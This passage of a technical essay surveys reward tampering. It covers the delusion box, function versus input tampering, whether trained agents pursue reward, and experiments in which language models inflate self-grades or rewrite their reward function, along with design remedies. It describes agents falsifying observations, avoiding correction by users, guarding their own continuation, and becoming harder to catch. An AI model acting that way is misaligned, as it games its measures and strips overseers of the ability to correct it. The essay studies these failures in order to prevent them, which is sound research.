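so each honest step costs the agent at least $1 - r_{\text{task}}$, however much or little it cares about the future.

This conclusion depends largely on the assumptions that tampering never fails and that nobody stops it. If each step of tampering instead carries a probability $q$ that someone notices and cuts off all further reward, tampering that yields 1 per step is worth $1/(1-\gamma(1-q))$. When $\gamma$ is 0.99 and honest work yields 0.9 per step, honest work is worth 90. Tampering is worth 100 if nobody ever notices, but only about 50 if $q$ is 1%, and it beats honest work only when $q$ is below about 0.11%. Supervision can therefore make honest work the better plan even for an agent that cares only about the signal, but it also gives that agent a reason to make itself harder to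 catch.

### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) introduces a hypothetical device, the *delusion box*, that lets an agent rewrite its own observations before they reach it. Each action has two parts. One part acts on the world, and the other is a short program that specifies how the box changes the next observation. At the start, the box passes all observations through unchanged.

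Ring and Orseau modelled their idealized agents on AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, gives more weight to simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected utility. No computer could run such an agent exactly, but it is useful in this argument because it will find a better plan if one exists, which makes the third premise true by assumption. They compared four agents that plan in the same way but score different things.

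| Agent | What it scores | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | The reward number in its observation | Sets the number to 1 for good |
| Goal seeker | Reaching a goal once, as judged from its observations, the sooner the better | Shows itself the shortest series of observations that counts as success |
| Prediction seeker | Correct predictions of its next observation | Feeds itself a series that is easy to predict |
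| Knowledge seeker | How many hypotheses about the environment its observations rule out | Does not keep using it |

The reinforcement learner doesn't need to be certain that the box exists. Let $P$ be the probability it assigns to the box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without using the box if there is one. Using the box is worth at least $P$ per step. Not using it is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even if the agent would earn the full reward of 1 in a world with no box. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, when

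$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

The agent needs to be about 67% sure if honest work would earn 0.5, and about 91% sure if honest work would earn 0.9.

The goal seeker uses the box at a much lower $P$, because in Ring and Orseau's set-up its score halves with every step of delay. If three well-chosen observations would count as success and the real work would take ten steps, the agent uses the box once $P$ exceeds $2^{3-10}$, or about 0.8%. This agent has no reward signal. It has a goal in the everyday sense, but the test for reaching it depends only on observations, so the agent can pass without doing the real work.

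The knowledge seeker behaves differently because the box can only return what the agent's own program tells it to. The agent already knows what it will see, so its observations rule out no hypotheses about the world beyond the box. Since the knowledge seeker's score is also a function of its observations, an agent scored on observations has a reason to falsify them only if doing so raises its score, as the second premise requires.

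Ring and Orseau argue for these results informally and don't prove them, and their argument about the knowledge seeker covers only a version that already knows how its environment works. They conclude that a knowledge seeker may be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence, since it behaves as its designers intended. That is a weak recommendation unless the designers want only knowledge, because a knowledge seeker has no reason to shelve a mug and might learn the most from people by upsetting them.

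Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control the channel through which its users reward it, as the article *Delusion Box* notes. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, calls the delusion box a precise analogue of the experiments with electrodes in rats' brains when the agent is a reinforcement learner. The analogy is looser for agents with no reward signal, though he thinks the box is the natural way to extend it to them.

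### Tampering and survival

Ring and Orseau argue that an agent that has set its own reward to 1 will stay passive and leave others alone only if nothing can happen to it. In the second half of their paper, the agent's program is part of the environment, which can read and change it. In one simple case, the environment can replace the reinforcement learner with a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and always gets a reward of 0.

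With the box, the original agent gets a reward of 1 at every step for as long as it exists. Only being replaced can now lower its total reward, so its best plan is the same as that of an agent that aims only to keep its own program intact. It can still see its surroundings, because it has falsified only the reward part of its observations. The goal seeker and the prediction seeker can't watch for danger, because they have to replace what they see. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal seeker might first look for a safe place to use the box, perhaps by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats.

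*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* argues that a reinforcement learner that takes control of its own reward may never become superintelligent, because it does not model itself and so cannot protect or improve its own hardware. Ring and Orseau reach a different conclusion because they assume an agent that observes its own program and can predict what will happen to it, which a learner that treats itself as outside its environment cannot do. A machine that works in the world for long enough would have plenty of evidence that it runs on hardware that people can switch off.

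Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, made a more general objection to building very capable agents with reinforcement learning. He argued that reinforcement learning defines an agent whose goal is to maximize expected reward, which is not a goal people have. People want clean rooms and cured diseases, and they arrange for the reward to arrive when those things happen. The agent has reason to pursue a clean room only while that is the best way to get reward. If Dewey is right, choosing more carefully when to give reward improves the agent's behaviour only until it finds an easier way to get reward. He proposed giving agents utility functions instead.

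### Changing the rule and changing its input

Everitt and colleagues turned these arguments into a causal analysis. In their terms, an agent has an *instrumental goal* to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its observed reward. They distinguish two places where an agent could intervene in the reward process. *Function tampering* changes the rule that computes the reward, while *input tampering* falsifies the information the rule uses.

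They illustrate function tampering with a version of their grid of rocks and diamonds in which two numbers set what each object in the goal area is worth:

$$R_t = \theta_{\text{diamond}} \times (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \theta_{\text{rock}} \times (\text{rocks in goal area})$$

The designer wants diamonds, so the intended values are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but the program starts with these values reversed by mistake. A user stands in the grid and corrects the mistake if the agent visits. Two squares also flip the values between +1 and −1 when the agent steps on them. The designer relies on the agent to visit the user and stay off those squares.

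Suppose the grid contains one diamond and two rocks, and the agent can push all three into the goal area. Once everything is in place, the rewards per step are as follows.

| Plan | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| Visit the user, then bring in the diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Avoid the user and bring in the rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Avoid the user, flip the diamond number to +1 and bring in everything | 3 | −1 |

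A standard reinforcement learner that has worked out how the grid behaves will choose the last plan. In the middle plan, the agent keeps a faulty rule in place by avoiding the person who would have corrected it. Everitt and colleagues also count this as function tampering, although the agent changes nothing. The middle plan has the worst outcome of the three by the designer's measure.

In the causal diagram, the designer hopes that the agent will earn reward along the upper path, but the lower one also exists:

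$$\text{action} \to \text{rocks and diamonds} \to \text{reward}$$

$$\text{action} \to \text{reward rule} \to \text{reward}$$

For input tampering, the unwanted path runs through the *observation function*, the relationship between the facts that matter for the task and what the sensors register:

$$\text{action} \to \text{observation function} \to \text{observation} \to \text{reward}$$

The fake diamonds that stick to the agent's view are an example of this. If the grid has one real diamond, an agent can earn 1 reward per step without using fakes. An agent that fills all four squares of its view with fakes and stands where it sees the goal area can earn up to 4 per step, even though the rule that counts diamonds is working as written.

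A designer can more easily examine changes to the reward rule than changes to the observation function. The reward rule is a program, so the designer can run it on any input and check the output. The observation function takes the state of the world as its input, so the designer can't test it as freely.

As with the mug, an agent that uses the same camera as the reward program has some reason to keep its observations accurate. If fake diamonds fill its view, it can't see the real ones or navigate by sight. But it can memorize the route first, or delay the falsification until it no longer needs to see. Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learner avoids this problem entirely because it changes only the reward number in its observation.

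The diagrams show only where an agent could have a reason to tamper, and the grids give examples where it does. If the rule already gave the maximum reward in every state, the agent would gain nothing by changing it. What counts as tampering also depends on the designer's intentions. If the grid above is described as an ordinary decision problem, its squares differ only in how much reward they lead to. To identify tampering, someone has to say which squares represent the reward rule and what the agent should have left alone.

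A designer might try to make the second premise false by isolating or encrypting the reward process. Everitt and colleagues doubt this would work indefinitely against increasingly capable agents, and prefer to design agents that have no reason to tamper.

### Whether trained agents pursue reward

All of these arguments assume the first premise in how they define the agent. Dewey's objection concerns agents whose goal is reward, and Everitt and colleagues use "reinforcement learning agent" for any agent that optimizes a cumulative reward signal. But engineers usually use the term for an agent that has learned from reward, and an agent could learn from reward without having reward as its goal.

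The two ideas are easy to confuse because of the reward hypothesis, the view that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing a reward signal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists it among three dogmas that have shaped the field. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) rejects the usual way of applying this idea to trained agents. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward, and he argues that reinforcement learning will not usually produce one.

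His argument concerns *policy-gradient* methods, which adjust an agent's tendencies to act directly. In the simplest of them, called REINFORCE, each action changes the agent's parameters by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(r - \bar r)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that action more likely. The difference between the reward $r$ and its recent average $\bar r$ determines how far to move and whether to move along that direction or against it. The reward appears only as a multiplier on a change to the agent, so the formula does not require the agent to represent the reward, predict it or care about it.

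Turner imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. When the person presses the button, the robot's network is processing trash, cans and arm movements, so training strengthens whatever in the network led to those movements. If the robot later learns that the button causes these changes, it still has no obvious reason to press it, because training has strengthened its tendency to put trash away rather than a tendency to get the button pressed.

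An action that the agent never takes never appears in the formula as $a$. Suppose that the untrained robot would press the button itself about once in a million attempts at the task. The chance that it does so in 10,000 attempts is about 1%, so training will almost certainly end without rewarding it. Theorems that guarantee the highest possible reward assume an agent that keeps trying everything, and Turner points out that a real machine that tried everything would soon destroy itself.

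This is also an objection to the third premise, since an agent that learns only from what it has done can take a long time to find a plan, if it finds one. The objection applies less to agents with a world model, such as DreamerV3, which might need only a few accidental examples. Turner has considered some designs with world models and thinks his main lessons carry over, but he accepts that these designs could affect which values an agent acquires. He also accepts that AIXI would take control of its reward, but denies that training produces anything like AIXI.

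*Reward Function Design* describes a position between these two. In many designs, an agent judges a new plan with its learned value estimate and consults the reward only after carrying the plan out. Training pulls the value estimate towards the reward in familiar situations, but the two can differ on plans the agent has never tried. This difference can protect the agent, because if it estimates that seizing control of the reward would be bad, it won't do so and will never get the reward that would have changed the estimate. But the protection is fragile, since with more training the value estimate may match the reward so closely that the agent starts to exploit errors in the reward. *Reward Function Design* treats wireheading as a special case of this. A correction also comes too late if it arrives only after the agent has rewritten its reward rule.

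Turner expects an agent with established goals to defend them. A robot that cares about putting trash away and understands what the button does can predict that pressing it would make the robot care about buttons. Less trash would then end up in cans, so the robot leaves the button alone. This argument requires the robot to have cared about trash before it understood the button, and to think about how its own motives might change. Even then, the robot might tamper with its reward process without wanting reward. In a note to the essay, Turner quotes Quintin Pope's remark that such a robot might want control of the button to stop anyone from changing its values.

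### The reply from selection

Turner argues that training doesn't necessarily produce agents that pursue reward, even though it keeps whatever gets high reward. Evolution selected animals for leaving descendants, but people do not spend their lives trying to leave as many as possible. He adds that selecting for reward selects equally for everything that goes with it. If an agent gets a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training equally favours agents that seek reward, the goal, or red objects.

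The second answer depends on a perfect match between reward and goal during training, but real scoring systems make mistakes. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 training tasks have a faulty scorer, which gives full marks for something other than the intended result. On the other 980, an agent that does the tasks and an agent that seeks reward behave identically and both average 0.9. On the faulty 20, the agent that does the tasks still gets 0.9 but the reward seeker gets 1, so their overall averages are 0.900 and 0.902. Long training can magnify this small advantage. However, an agent could close the gap without seeking reward, by learning a separate bad habit for each faulty task.

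Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, developed the reply more fully in December 2025, in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. It argues that we should expect an AI to have motives whose resulting behaviour causes those motives to be selected. Reward-seeking meets this condition, but so do several rival motives, including some long-term goals that have little to do with the training tasks. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives two reasons to take reward-seeking seriously as one of these candidates. It is a simple goal, and it needs no extra reasoning about why doing well in training would serve a further end. Both reasons also support close relatives of reward-seeking, which *Fitness-Seekers* calls fitness-seeking.

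So the reply makes reward-seeking plausible without showing that it will happen. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* concedes that the model leaves out how an AI's own reflection affects its motives, and such reflection is what stops Turner's trash robot from pressing the button. It also stresses that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different results later, depending on the motive behind it. A narrower version of Turner's claim still holds. As *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* puts it, training with current methods "does not necessarily result" in a system that acts to maximize its reward function. Whether the first premise is true is therefore an empirical question about each trained system.

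Language models add a complication that Turner mentioned in 2022 but had not yet analysed. His trash robot has no concept of reward when training begins, whereas a language model learns to predict a large amount of text, some of it about reinforcement learning, before it is trained on reward. The model may therefore already have thoughts about reward that this training can strengthen.

### What language models do

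A language model that gets a high score without doing its task may have exploited a badly specified task or interfered with the measurement. A model asked to write a program exploits the specification if it leaves the tests unchanged and its program passes them all without doing the job they were meant to check. It interferes with the measurement if it changes the tests or the recorded score. Africa and Ting use "wireheading" only for interference, and they point out that the remedies are different. A designer can correct a bad specification by writing a better one, but preventing interference requires a system in which the model can't control its own score.

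The line between exploitation and input tampering is not always clear. Africa and Ting cite a robot hand that learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be holding the object. They class this as exploitation, but by Everitt and colleagues' definition it looks more like input tampering, because with the hand in the way, the picture would be much the same whether or not the hand had grasped the object.

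Africa and Ting tested what happens when a language model openly controls the measurement. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with REINFORCE under three conditions. The tasks were classifying film reviews as positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing a news article in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples.

| Condition | Does the model grade its own answer? | What sets the reward? |
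|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An external score |
| Honest | Yes | An external score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

The models in the Honest and Selfgrade conditions received the same instructions, so the comparison isolates the effect of letting the grade set the reward. On summarization, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade condition quickly rose to about 0.95, while the external score for its summaries stayed near 0.05. In the Control condition, the external score was about 0.20.

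Africa and Ting measured grade inflation as the average self-grade minus the average external score. On summarization, it was about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and about 0.55 in the Honest condition, so more than half of the inflation appeared even when the model got no reward for a high grade. Africa and Ting attribute this part to overconfidence the models already had, but some of it may come from scoring the summaries with ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. A good summary in different words gets a low score, and a model that grades it 0.7 then looks overconfident. On film reviews, where the right answer is clear, inflation was only about 0.20 in the Selfgrade condition. The Honest condition showed little or no inflation on reviews or arithmetic.

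The experiment shows that training will push a model's self-assessments upwards if they determine its reward. This matters in practice because several current training methods rely on models to judge their own work. The experiment is weaker evidence about motives, because the grade was an output the model was supposed to produce, so it did not have to discover anything, overcome any safeguard or form a plan. REINFORCE makes an action more likely when it brings above-average reward, and here the action was writing down a high number. A model with no notion of reward would have changed in the same way, as Turner's account of reward predicts. The summaries did not improve, which is unsurprising because their quality had no direct effect on the reward.

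Mistral still got about 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that more capable models may treat honest work and inflation as two sources of reward that add up. But correct answers earned nothing in this condition, so Mistral may have kept giving them because it could already add single digits and the training gave it no reason to stop. Africa and Ting caution that two small models and one very simple form of manipulation are weak evidence about larger systems, which might not manipulate their grades or might do so more subtly. They add that a model that understands its situation could inflate its grades even when they don't set its reward, for instance to influence whether people deploy it.

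Experiments in which the model must take deliberate steps to tamper are closer to the original argument. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), researchers at Anthropic trained a language model on a series of tasks with increasingly serious loopholes, then gave it the opportunity to change its own reward function. It did so in well under 1% of trials. This low rate is hard to reconcile with a model that mainly wants reward, but the fact that it tampered at all suggests that it learned something general from the earlier loopholes. The systems tested were much less capable than current ones.

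A model's statements about reward don't establish its motives either. If it writes, while working on a problem, that a step will get it a higher reward, it may mean only that the step is a good one, it may be repeating the way people write about AI, or it may want the score as a means to something else. Exploiting a scorer doesn't require an internal representation of it, and a model that does represent the scorer accurately may not care what score it gets.

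Some researchers still think that current systems have something like a drive to score well. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* describes an AI that largely wants to help but also wants a good score, which makes it do sloppy work and tend to exploit its tasks. The paper calls this "somewhat similar to the current situation", which is an informed opinion, not a measurement. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* says the main near-term danger is systems that try to perform well only in ways that someone can check. It adds that such motives may be unstable, and that a modest wish for a good score could become more ambitious and better coordinated while the system is in use.

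Anthropic offers a different account, the persona selection model. A language model learns from its training text to imitate many kinds of characters, and later training selects one of them, the Assistant. On this view, the Assistant's traits largely determine how the system behaves. If a model cheats on a test, the reason might be that its character is lazy or dishonest, with no special interest in the reward computed during training. The two accounts are partly compatible, since an AI obsessed with reward is also a character that appears in a good deal of text.

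Turner's definition suggests a way to distinguish a model that seeks reward from one that has merely picked up careless habits from thousands of imperfectly checked tasks. One would give a trained model repeated choices between a high score with the task undone and a finished task with no score, across many kinds of work, and make sure that it believed the offer. Even then, the result would need careful interpretation for a model that has finished training. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the process that shapes an agent from what the agent's own actions aim at, and notes that the two differ once training stops. A deployed model whose parameters no longer change receives no reward. If it had learned to seek reward, it might still try to satisfy anything that resembles a check and neglect whatever nobody inspects, but a model with careless habits might do much the same.

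## Evaluating plans by inferred states instead of signals

The argument that agents will tamper assumes an agent that chooses the plan it expects to produce the most reward signal. Several researchers have designed agents that choose plans differently. Some of these agents score the state of the world they infer. Others judge every possible future by their current scoring rule, even a future in which someone has changed the rule. Researchers often combine the two ideas, but each protects against a different kind of tampering.

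### Utility computed from a learned model

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, took his idea partly from thinking about his dogs. He couldn't see them but was confident they were in the kitchen, and he believed they were resting because he couldn't hear them. He wants them to be happy, and he used his mental model of the house to judge that they were. A film on television gives him false observations, but he doesn't revise his beliefs about the real world because he knows the film is make-believe.

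His agent works in two steps. It begins by inferring a model of the environment from its history $h$ of actions and observations. The candidates are programs $q$ that could have produced those observations, and the agent picks the most probable one:

$$\lambda(h) = \arg\max_q P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q)$$

The prior $\rho(q)$ is $2^{-|q|}$, where $|q|$ is the program's length in bits, so shorter programs have higher priors. Suppose a "biased" program outputs 1 with probability 0.8 at each step, and a "fair" program, one bit shorter, outputs 1 with probability 0.5. After the observations 1, 0, 1, the biased program gives the history a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128 and the fair one gives it 0.125. The fair program's prior is twice as high, so the agent picks it. After ten observations with eight 1s, the probabilities are about 0.0067 for the biased program and 0.0010 for the fair one, and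 the agent switches to the biased program.

The agent then computes utility from the chosen model, $q_0$. A program can have internal states $z$ that never appear in its output, and these are the model's version of hidden states. The utility of a history is an average over them:

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q_0)\; u_{q_0}(h,z)$$

When $u_{q_0}$ depends on a hidden state, as in Hibbard's examples, the observations affect the score by changing how probable each internal state is.

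In the simpler of his two examples, the environment contains a bit that keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new value at random. The agent looks at the bit and guesses its value at the next step, scoring 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. It can also use a delusion box, a switch that replaces what it sees with a bit the agent chooses.

During training, the agent experiments with the switch. When it turns the box on for a step or two and then off again, it sees the same value it saw before turning the box on. Something other than the observation must have stored that value, so the best model contains a hidden bit as well as an observed one. The designer wrote the utility function before this model existed, so the function couldn't refer to the hidden bit directly. Instead, it contains a description, "the environment variable that is observed", which the agent matches to a part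 of its model when training ends.

An agent that always looks can predict the bit on three steps out of four and must guess blindly on the other, so it averages (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. An agent that leaves the box on always guesses blindly and averages 0.5. Hibbard gives both figures. The table adds a third plan and the scores the agent would get if the designer compared its guesses with the observed bit instead.

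| Plan | Guess compared with the observed bit | Guess compared with the inferred bit |
|---|---|---|
| Always look | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Always use the box | 1 | 0.5 |
| Look once after each random change and use the box otherwise | 0.875 | 0.875 |

The bottom row shows a limit of the argument. With one look after each change, the agent learns everything it can know for the next three steps. It loses no information by using the box during those steps, so it is indifferent to doing so, like the robot that could cover the lens after trying to shelve the mug. Hibbard makes a related point about deterministic environments, where an agent with an accurate model gains nothing from further observations. Scoring the inferred bit removes the agent's reason to falsify its observations, but gives it a reason to keep them accurate only while it still needs them.

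In his other example, the need lasts longer. The agent has to match a bit it never sees, which it infers from two bits it does see. At each step, the usual sequence has a 1% chance of breaking, so predictions from old observations become less reliable.

Hibbard acknowledges that two examples are not a general proof. His method also requires the designer to know something about the environment. Designers can program a complete model of chess in advance, but for the physical world they can only supply descriptions for the agent to match. If the utility function is 1 when John Smith is healthy, the agent has to find the parts of its model that correspond to John Smith and to his health. If it finds nothing, it fails or keeps searching. No known algorithm finds the most probable program, so a real agent would have to search a limited set of programs.

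*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) restates the proposal and points out that this kind of utility function depends on the agent's entire history, because the model does. The earlier reply to the sceptic still applies, since the function can give different scores to histories that end in the same observation.

### Rewards computed from beliefs

Everitt and colleagues adapted Hibbard's proposal to reinforcement learning. Their reward program takes the agent's belief state as input, instead of the usual observation. The belief state may be a list of probabilities or the internal activity of a recurrent network. Observations then matter only because they keep the beliefs accurate.

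To plan, the agent considers each possible policy $\pi$ and uses its world model to predict the belief states that would follow. It applies its present reward function, written $\theta_t$, to each of them, adds up the results, and chooses the policy with the highest total:

$$V^\pi = E\left[\sum_{i=t+1}^{m} R(b_i;\theta_t) \;\Big|\; b_t, \pi\right]$$

The mug example shows how much the choice of $R$ matters. Suppose the robot's reward is the probability it assigns to the mug being on the shelf. Its expected reward is then the same whether it looks at the shelf after trying to put the mug there or covers the lens. But a reward function can also give a reward only when the agent's beliefs make it clear that the task is done, as Everitt and colleagues suggest. For example, the robot could get 1 if it is at least 95% sure the mug is on the shelf, and 0 otherwise.

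| Plan | Reward equals the probability | Reward of 1 at 95% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Try, then look through a clear lens | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Try, then cover the lens | 0.6 | 0 |
| Cover the lens without trying | 0 | 0 |

The threshold gives the robot a reason to keep the lens clear, but it can also make the robot choose a method that works less often. Suppose another way of shelving the mug succeeds 70% of the time but knocks the camera off its mount. The robot would still choose the method that succeeds 60% of the time, because it can then check the result.

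Both versions score the beliefs the robot will hold later. That seemed dangerous when the robot could hire someone to tape up a photograph and then erase its memory of the deal. This agent avoids the problem because it predicts its later beliefs with its present world model, from everything it expects to do and see. That includes the deal, so it predicts that the mug will be on the table and the plan scores 0.

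Everitt and colleagues argue that an agent of this kind has no reason to interfere with its world model if three conditions hold. The reward function must stay fixed, the world model must affect the world only through the agent's actions, and the agent must plan as though it will always use its current world model, even if that model will change.

For belief-based rewards to solve input tampering, Everitt and colleagues also require that the reward function be able to tell from the belief state whether the agent has done the task. If it misreads some belief states, the agent may have a reason to bring those about. They think a designer could meet this condition in principle, because an agent that leaves its world model alone keeps a stable relationship between states of the world and its beliefs about them, so people can learn to interpret those beliefs.

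The agent's beliefs also have to contain the relevant fact. In the grid of rocks and diamonds, all the fake diamonds disappear from the agent's view if it tries to add a fifth. Because its view can clear again, a world model trained to predict future observations does better if it keeps track of the real diamonds behind the fakes.

### Judging every future by the present function

A belief-based reward function is little use if the agent can replace it and expects to benefit. A robot might, for example, rewrite the function to return 1 for every belief state. Dewey proposed a kind of agent that would not gain from this, the *observation-utility maximizer*. It predicts what will happen and applies its own utility function to the prediction, instead of predicting how much reward it will receive.

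The AI researcher Abram Demski explains the difference by imagining a box that calculates how well things are going. A reinforcement learner tries to predict and maximize the box's output, so it approves of tampering with the box to increase that output. An observation-utility agent uses the box as part of its own planning. It feeds each predicted future into the box as it is now, including futures in which someone has tampered with the box, so the tampering does not raise a plan's score.

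Demski compares the difference between the observation-utility agent and the reinforcement learner to the difference between using a word and mentioning it. "Paris is a city" uses the word, while "'Paris' has five letters" mentions it. The observation-utility agent evaluates plans with the current function in the box, while the reinforcement learner maximizes whatever "the function in the box" later refers to.

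Everitt and colleagues credit an early version of the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who designed a theoretical agent that can rewrite any part of its own program. They write the change as a change of subscript. A standard reinforcement learner planning at time $t$ maximizes the left-hand sum, and an agent that judges by its present function maximizes the right-hand one:

$$\sum_{i>t} R(s_i;\theta_i) \quad\longrightarrow\quad \sum_{i>t} R(s_i;\theta_t)$$

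In the earlier grid with one diamond and two rocks, the program wrongly rewards rocks and penalizes diamonds until the agent visits the user. The agent's plans earn the following rewards per step once everything is in place.

| Plan | By the function in force at that time | By the present function |
|---|---|---|
| Visit the user, then bring in the diamond | 1 | −1 |
| Avoid the user and bring in the rocks | 2 | 2 |
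| Avoid the user, flip the diamond number to +1 and bring in everything | 3 | 1 |

An agent that judges by its current function no longer flips the diamond number, because after the flip it would bring in a diamond, which its current function counts as a loss. But it still avoids the user for the same reason, and so protects a function that its designer got wrong.

Everitt and colleagues describe another version of the agent that doesn't resist correction. It plans as though its current function will govern all its later actions, even if that function is changed before then. It therefore expects to bring in the rocks and earn 2 whether or not it meets the user, so it has no reason to take a detour to avoid the user. In their grid, the user stands on the direct route and corrects the function as the agent walks past. The agent then plans with the corrected function and collects diamonds.

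This agent succeeds because its expectations about its own behaviour are wrong. Everitt and colleagues leave the choice between the versions to the designer, who must decide whether protecting the function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it. They note that some standard learning algorithms may already resemble one of the versions. Q-learning, which updates its estimates as if the agent will always take the best available action next, may ignore future changes. Some variants of SARSA, which uses the action the agent actually takes next, may take them into account.

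These conclusions depend on assumptions that can fail. The function must affect the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents can read it, the agent might change the function to convince them that it will cooperate. The score for a future must also depend on the state of the world at that time, not on which function is then in force. If the agent anticipates changes to its function, those changes must also reveal nothing about the world. Otherwise the agent might alter the function just to learn something from the user's reaction.

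Hibbard proved a similar result about agents that can rewrite their own programs. His agent uses its current utility function to judge every new program, and its current program already picks the best plan by that standard. No replacement can do strictly better, so the agent has no reason to switch. The proof assumes a constant discount factor, an environment that can neither read nor change the program, and an agent that rewrites itself only for a strict improvement. Hibbard points out that the proof doesn't require the utility function to depend on a model of the environment. An agent that scores raw observations would also have no reason to change its utility function.

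### Two protections against two kinds of tampering

Suppose the robot can edit its own scoring rule. It can try to shelve the mug, cover the lens with the photograph, or leave the mug on the table and rewrite the rule to always return 1. The rule may score either the camera's picture or the state the robot infers. When the robot compares these plans, it may score this evening's outcome by the rule it will have then or by the rule it has now.

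| | Rule applied to the picture | Rule applied to the inferred state |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot judges by the future rule** | Try 0.6, cover 1, rewrite 1. It has a reason for both kinds of tampering. | Try 0.6, cover 0, rewrite 1. It has a reason for function tampering. |
| **Robot judges by its present rule** | Try 0.6, cover 1, rewrite 0. It has a reason for input tampering. | Try 0.6, cover 0, rewrite 0. It has no reason for either. |

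Of the two plans, judging by the present rule changes only the value of rewriting the rule, which falls from 1 to 0, while scoring inferred states changes only the value of covering the lens.

Ring and Orseau's goal seeker belongs in the bottom left cell. Its test for success was fixed, and it had no reason to alter the test because it could use the delusion box to show itself observations that passed. The top right cell is less familiar. Everitt and colleagues explain that a better-informed reward function doesn't prevent function tampering, because even a function that can detect every kind of interference can't penalize the agent once another function has replaced it.

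The table also helps assess a claim by Demski and Scott Garrabrant in *Embedded Agency* (2019). They write that an advanced reinforcement learner will keep working against each method a designer tries to stop it from wireheading, but that "the problem vanishes" with observation-utility agents. This is true of tampering with Demski's box, but for input tampering it depends on the utility function. Dewey's functions take the agent's history of actions and observations as input. The robot will cover the lens if its function uses only the latest picture, but not if the function uses the whole history to calculate the probability that the mug is on the shelf.

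Everitt and colleagues base rewards on the agent's beliefs and have it judge plans by its present reward function, which gives an agent like the one in the bottom right cell. Under their assumptions, it has no reason to tamper with either the reward function or its input. They leave open the problem of writing a reward function that rewards the right thing.

### Reward as evidence about an unknown utility function

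All these designs need someone to write a function that scores the agent's internal representation of the world, which is hard when the representation is the activity of a neural network. Rewarding an agent when it does well is much easier. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) tries to keep this advantage with an agent that treats the reward as evidence about a utility function it doesn't know, much as de Font-Reaulx later proposed for people.

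In their model, the agent takes one action, which leads to a state $s$. A person whose true utility function is $u^*$ sees the state and issues an inner reward $\check r = u^*(s)$. The agent receives

$$r = d_s(\check r)$$

where $d_s$ is the *self-delusion function*, which represents whatever the agent has done to its own sensor. If the sensor is intact, $d_s$ passes the reward on unchanged. If the agent has fixed the sensor at 1, $d_s$ gives 1 whatever the person issued.

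The agent has two sets of beliefs. One set, $B$, predicts what will happen: $B(s \mid a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to state $s$, and $B(r \mid s)$ is the probability of then receiving the signal $r$. The other set, $C$, concerns the person's wishes. $C(u)$ is the prior probability that $u$ is the true utility function. It implies a prediction of the reward that an intact sensor would report,

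$$C(r \mid s) = \sum_{u:\,u(s)=r} C(u)$$

which adds up the probabilities of all the utility functions that give $s$ the score $r$. When a reward arrives, the agent rules out every utility function that would have given a different one, and Bayes' rule supplies the new probabilities $C(u \mid s,r)$. It values an action by the utility it expects to find after this update:

$$V(a) = \sum_s B(s \mid a) \sum_u u(s) \sum_r C(u \mid s,r)\,B(r \mid s)$$

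The signal $r$ appears in this formula only as evidence, but Everitt and Hutter prove that the agent behaves exactly like an ordinary reinforcement learner. After the agent receives $r$, every utility function that it still considers possible gives the state a score of $r$, so the average is also $r$. The agent therefore treats the signal as the state's true score, even when it could predict that signal from its own tampering.

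They illustrate this with a game of chess in which the agent can reach either a neutral position or a lost one. The agent gives a probability of 2/3 to a utility function $u_1$, under which losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to $u_2$, under which losing is worth +1, as in giveaway chess. Both functions assign 0 to the neutral position. The correct function is $u_1$.

If the agent loses with an intact sensor, it expects −1 with probability 2/3 and +1 with probability 1/3, an average of −1/3. If it loses with the sensor fixed at 1, it will certainly receive 1. That signal rules out $u_1$, so the agent becomes certain that losing was the goal.

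| Action | Signal the agent predicts ($B$) | Signal an intact sensor would give ($C$) | Value | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the neutral position, sensor intact | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Lose, sensor intact | −1 (2/3) or +1 (1/3) | −1 (2/3) or +1 (1/3) | −1/3 | yes |
| Lose, sensor fixed at 1 | +1 | −1 (2/3) or +1 (1/3) | 1 | no |

Without further restrictions, the agent loses on purpose with its sensor fixed. Everitt and Hutter therefore restrict it to *consistency-preserving* actions, for which the two predictions agree in every state that the action could lead to:

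$$B(s \mid a) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s) \quad \text{for every } r$$

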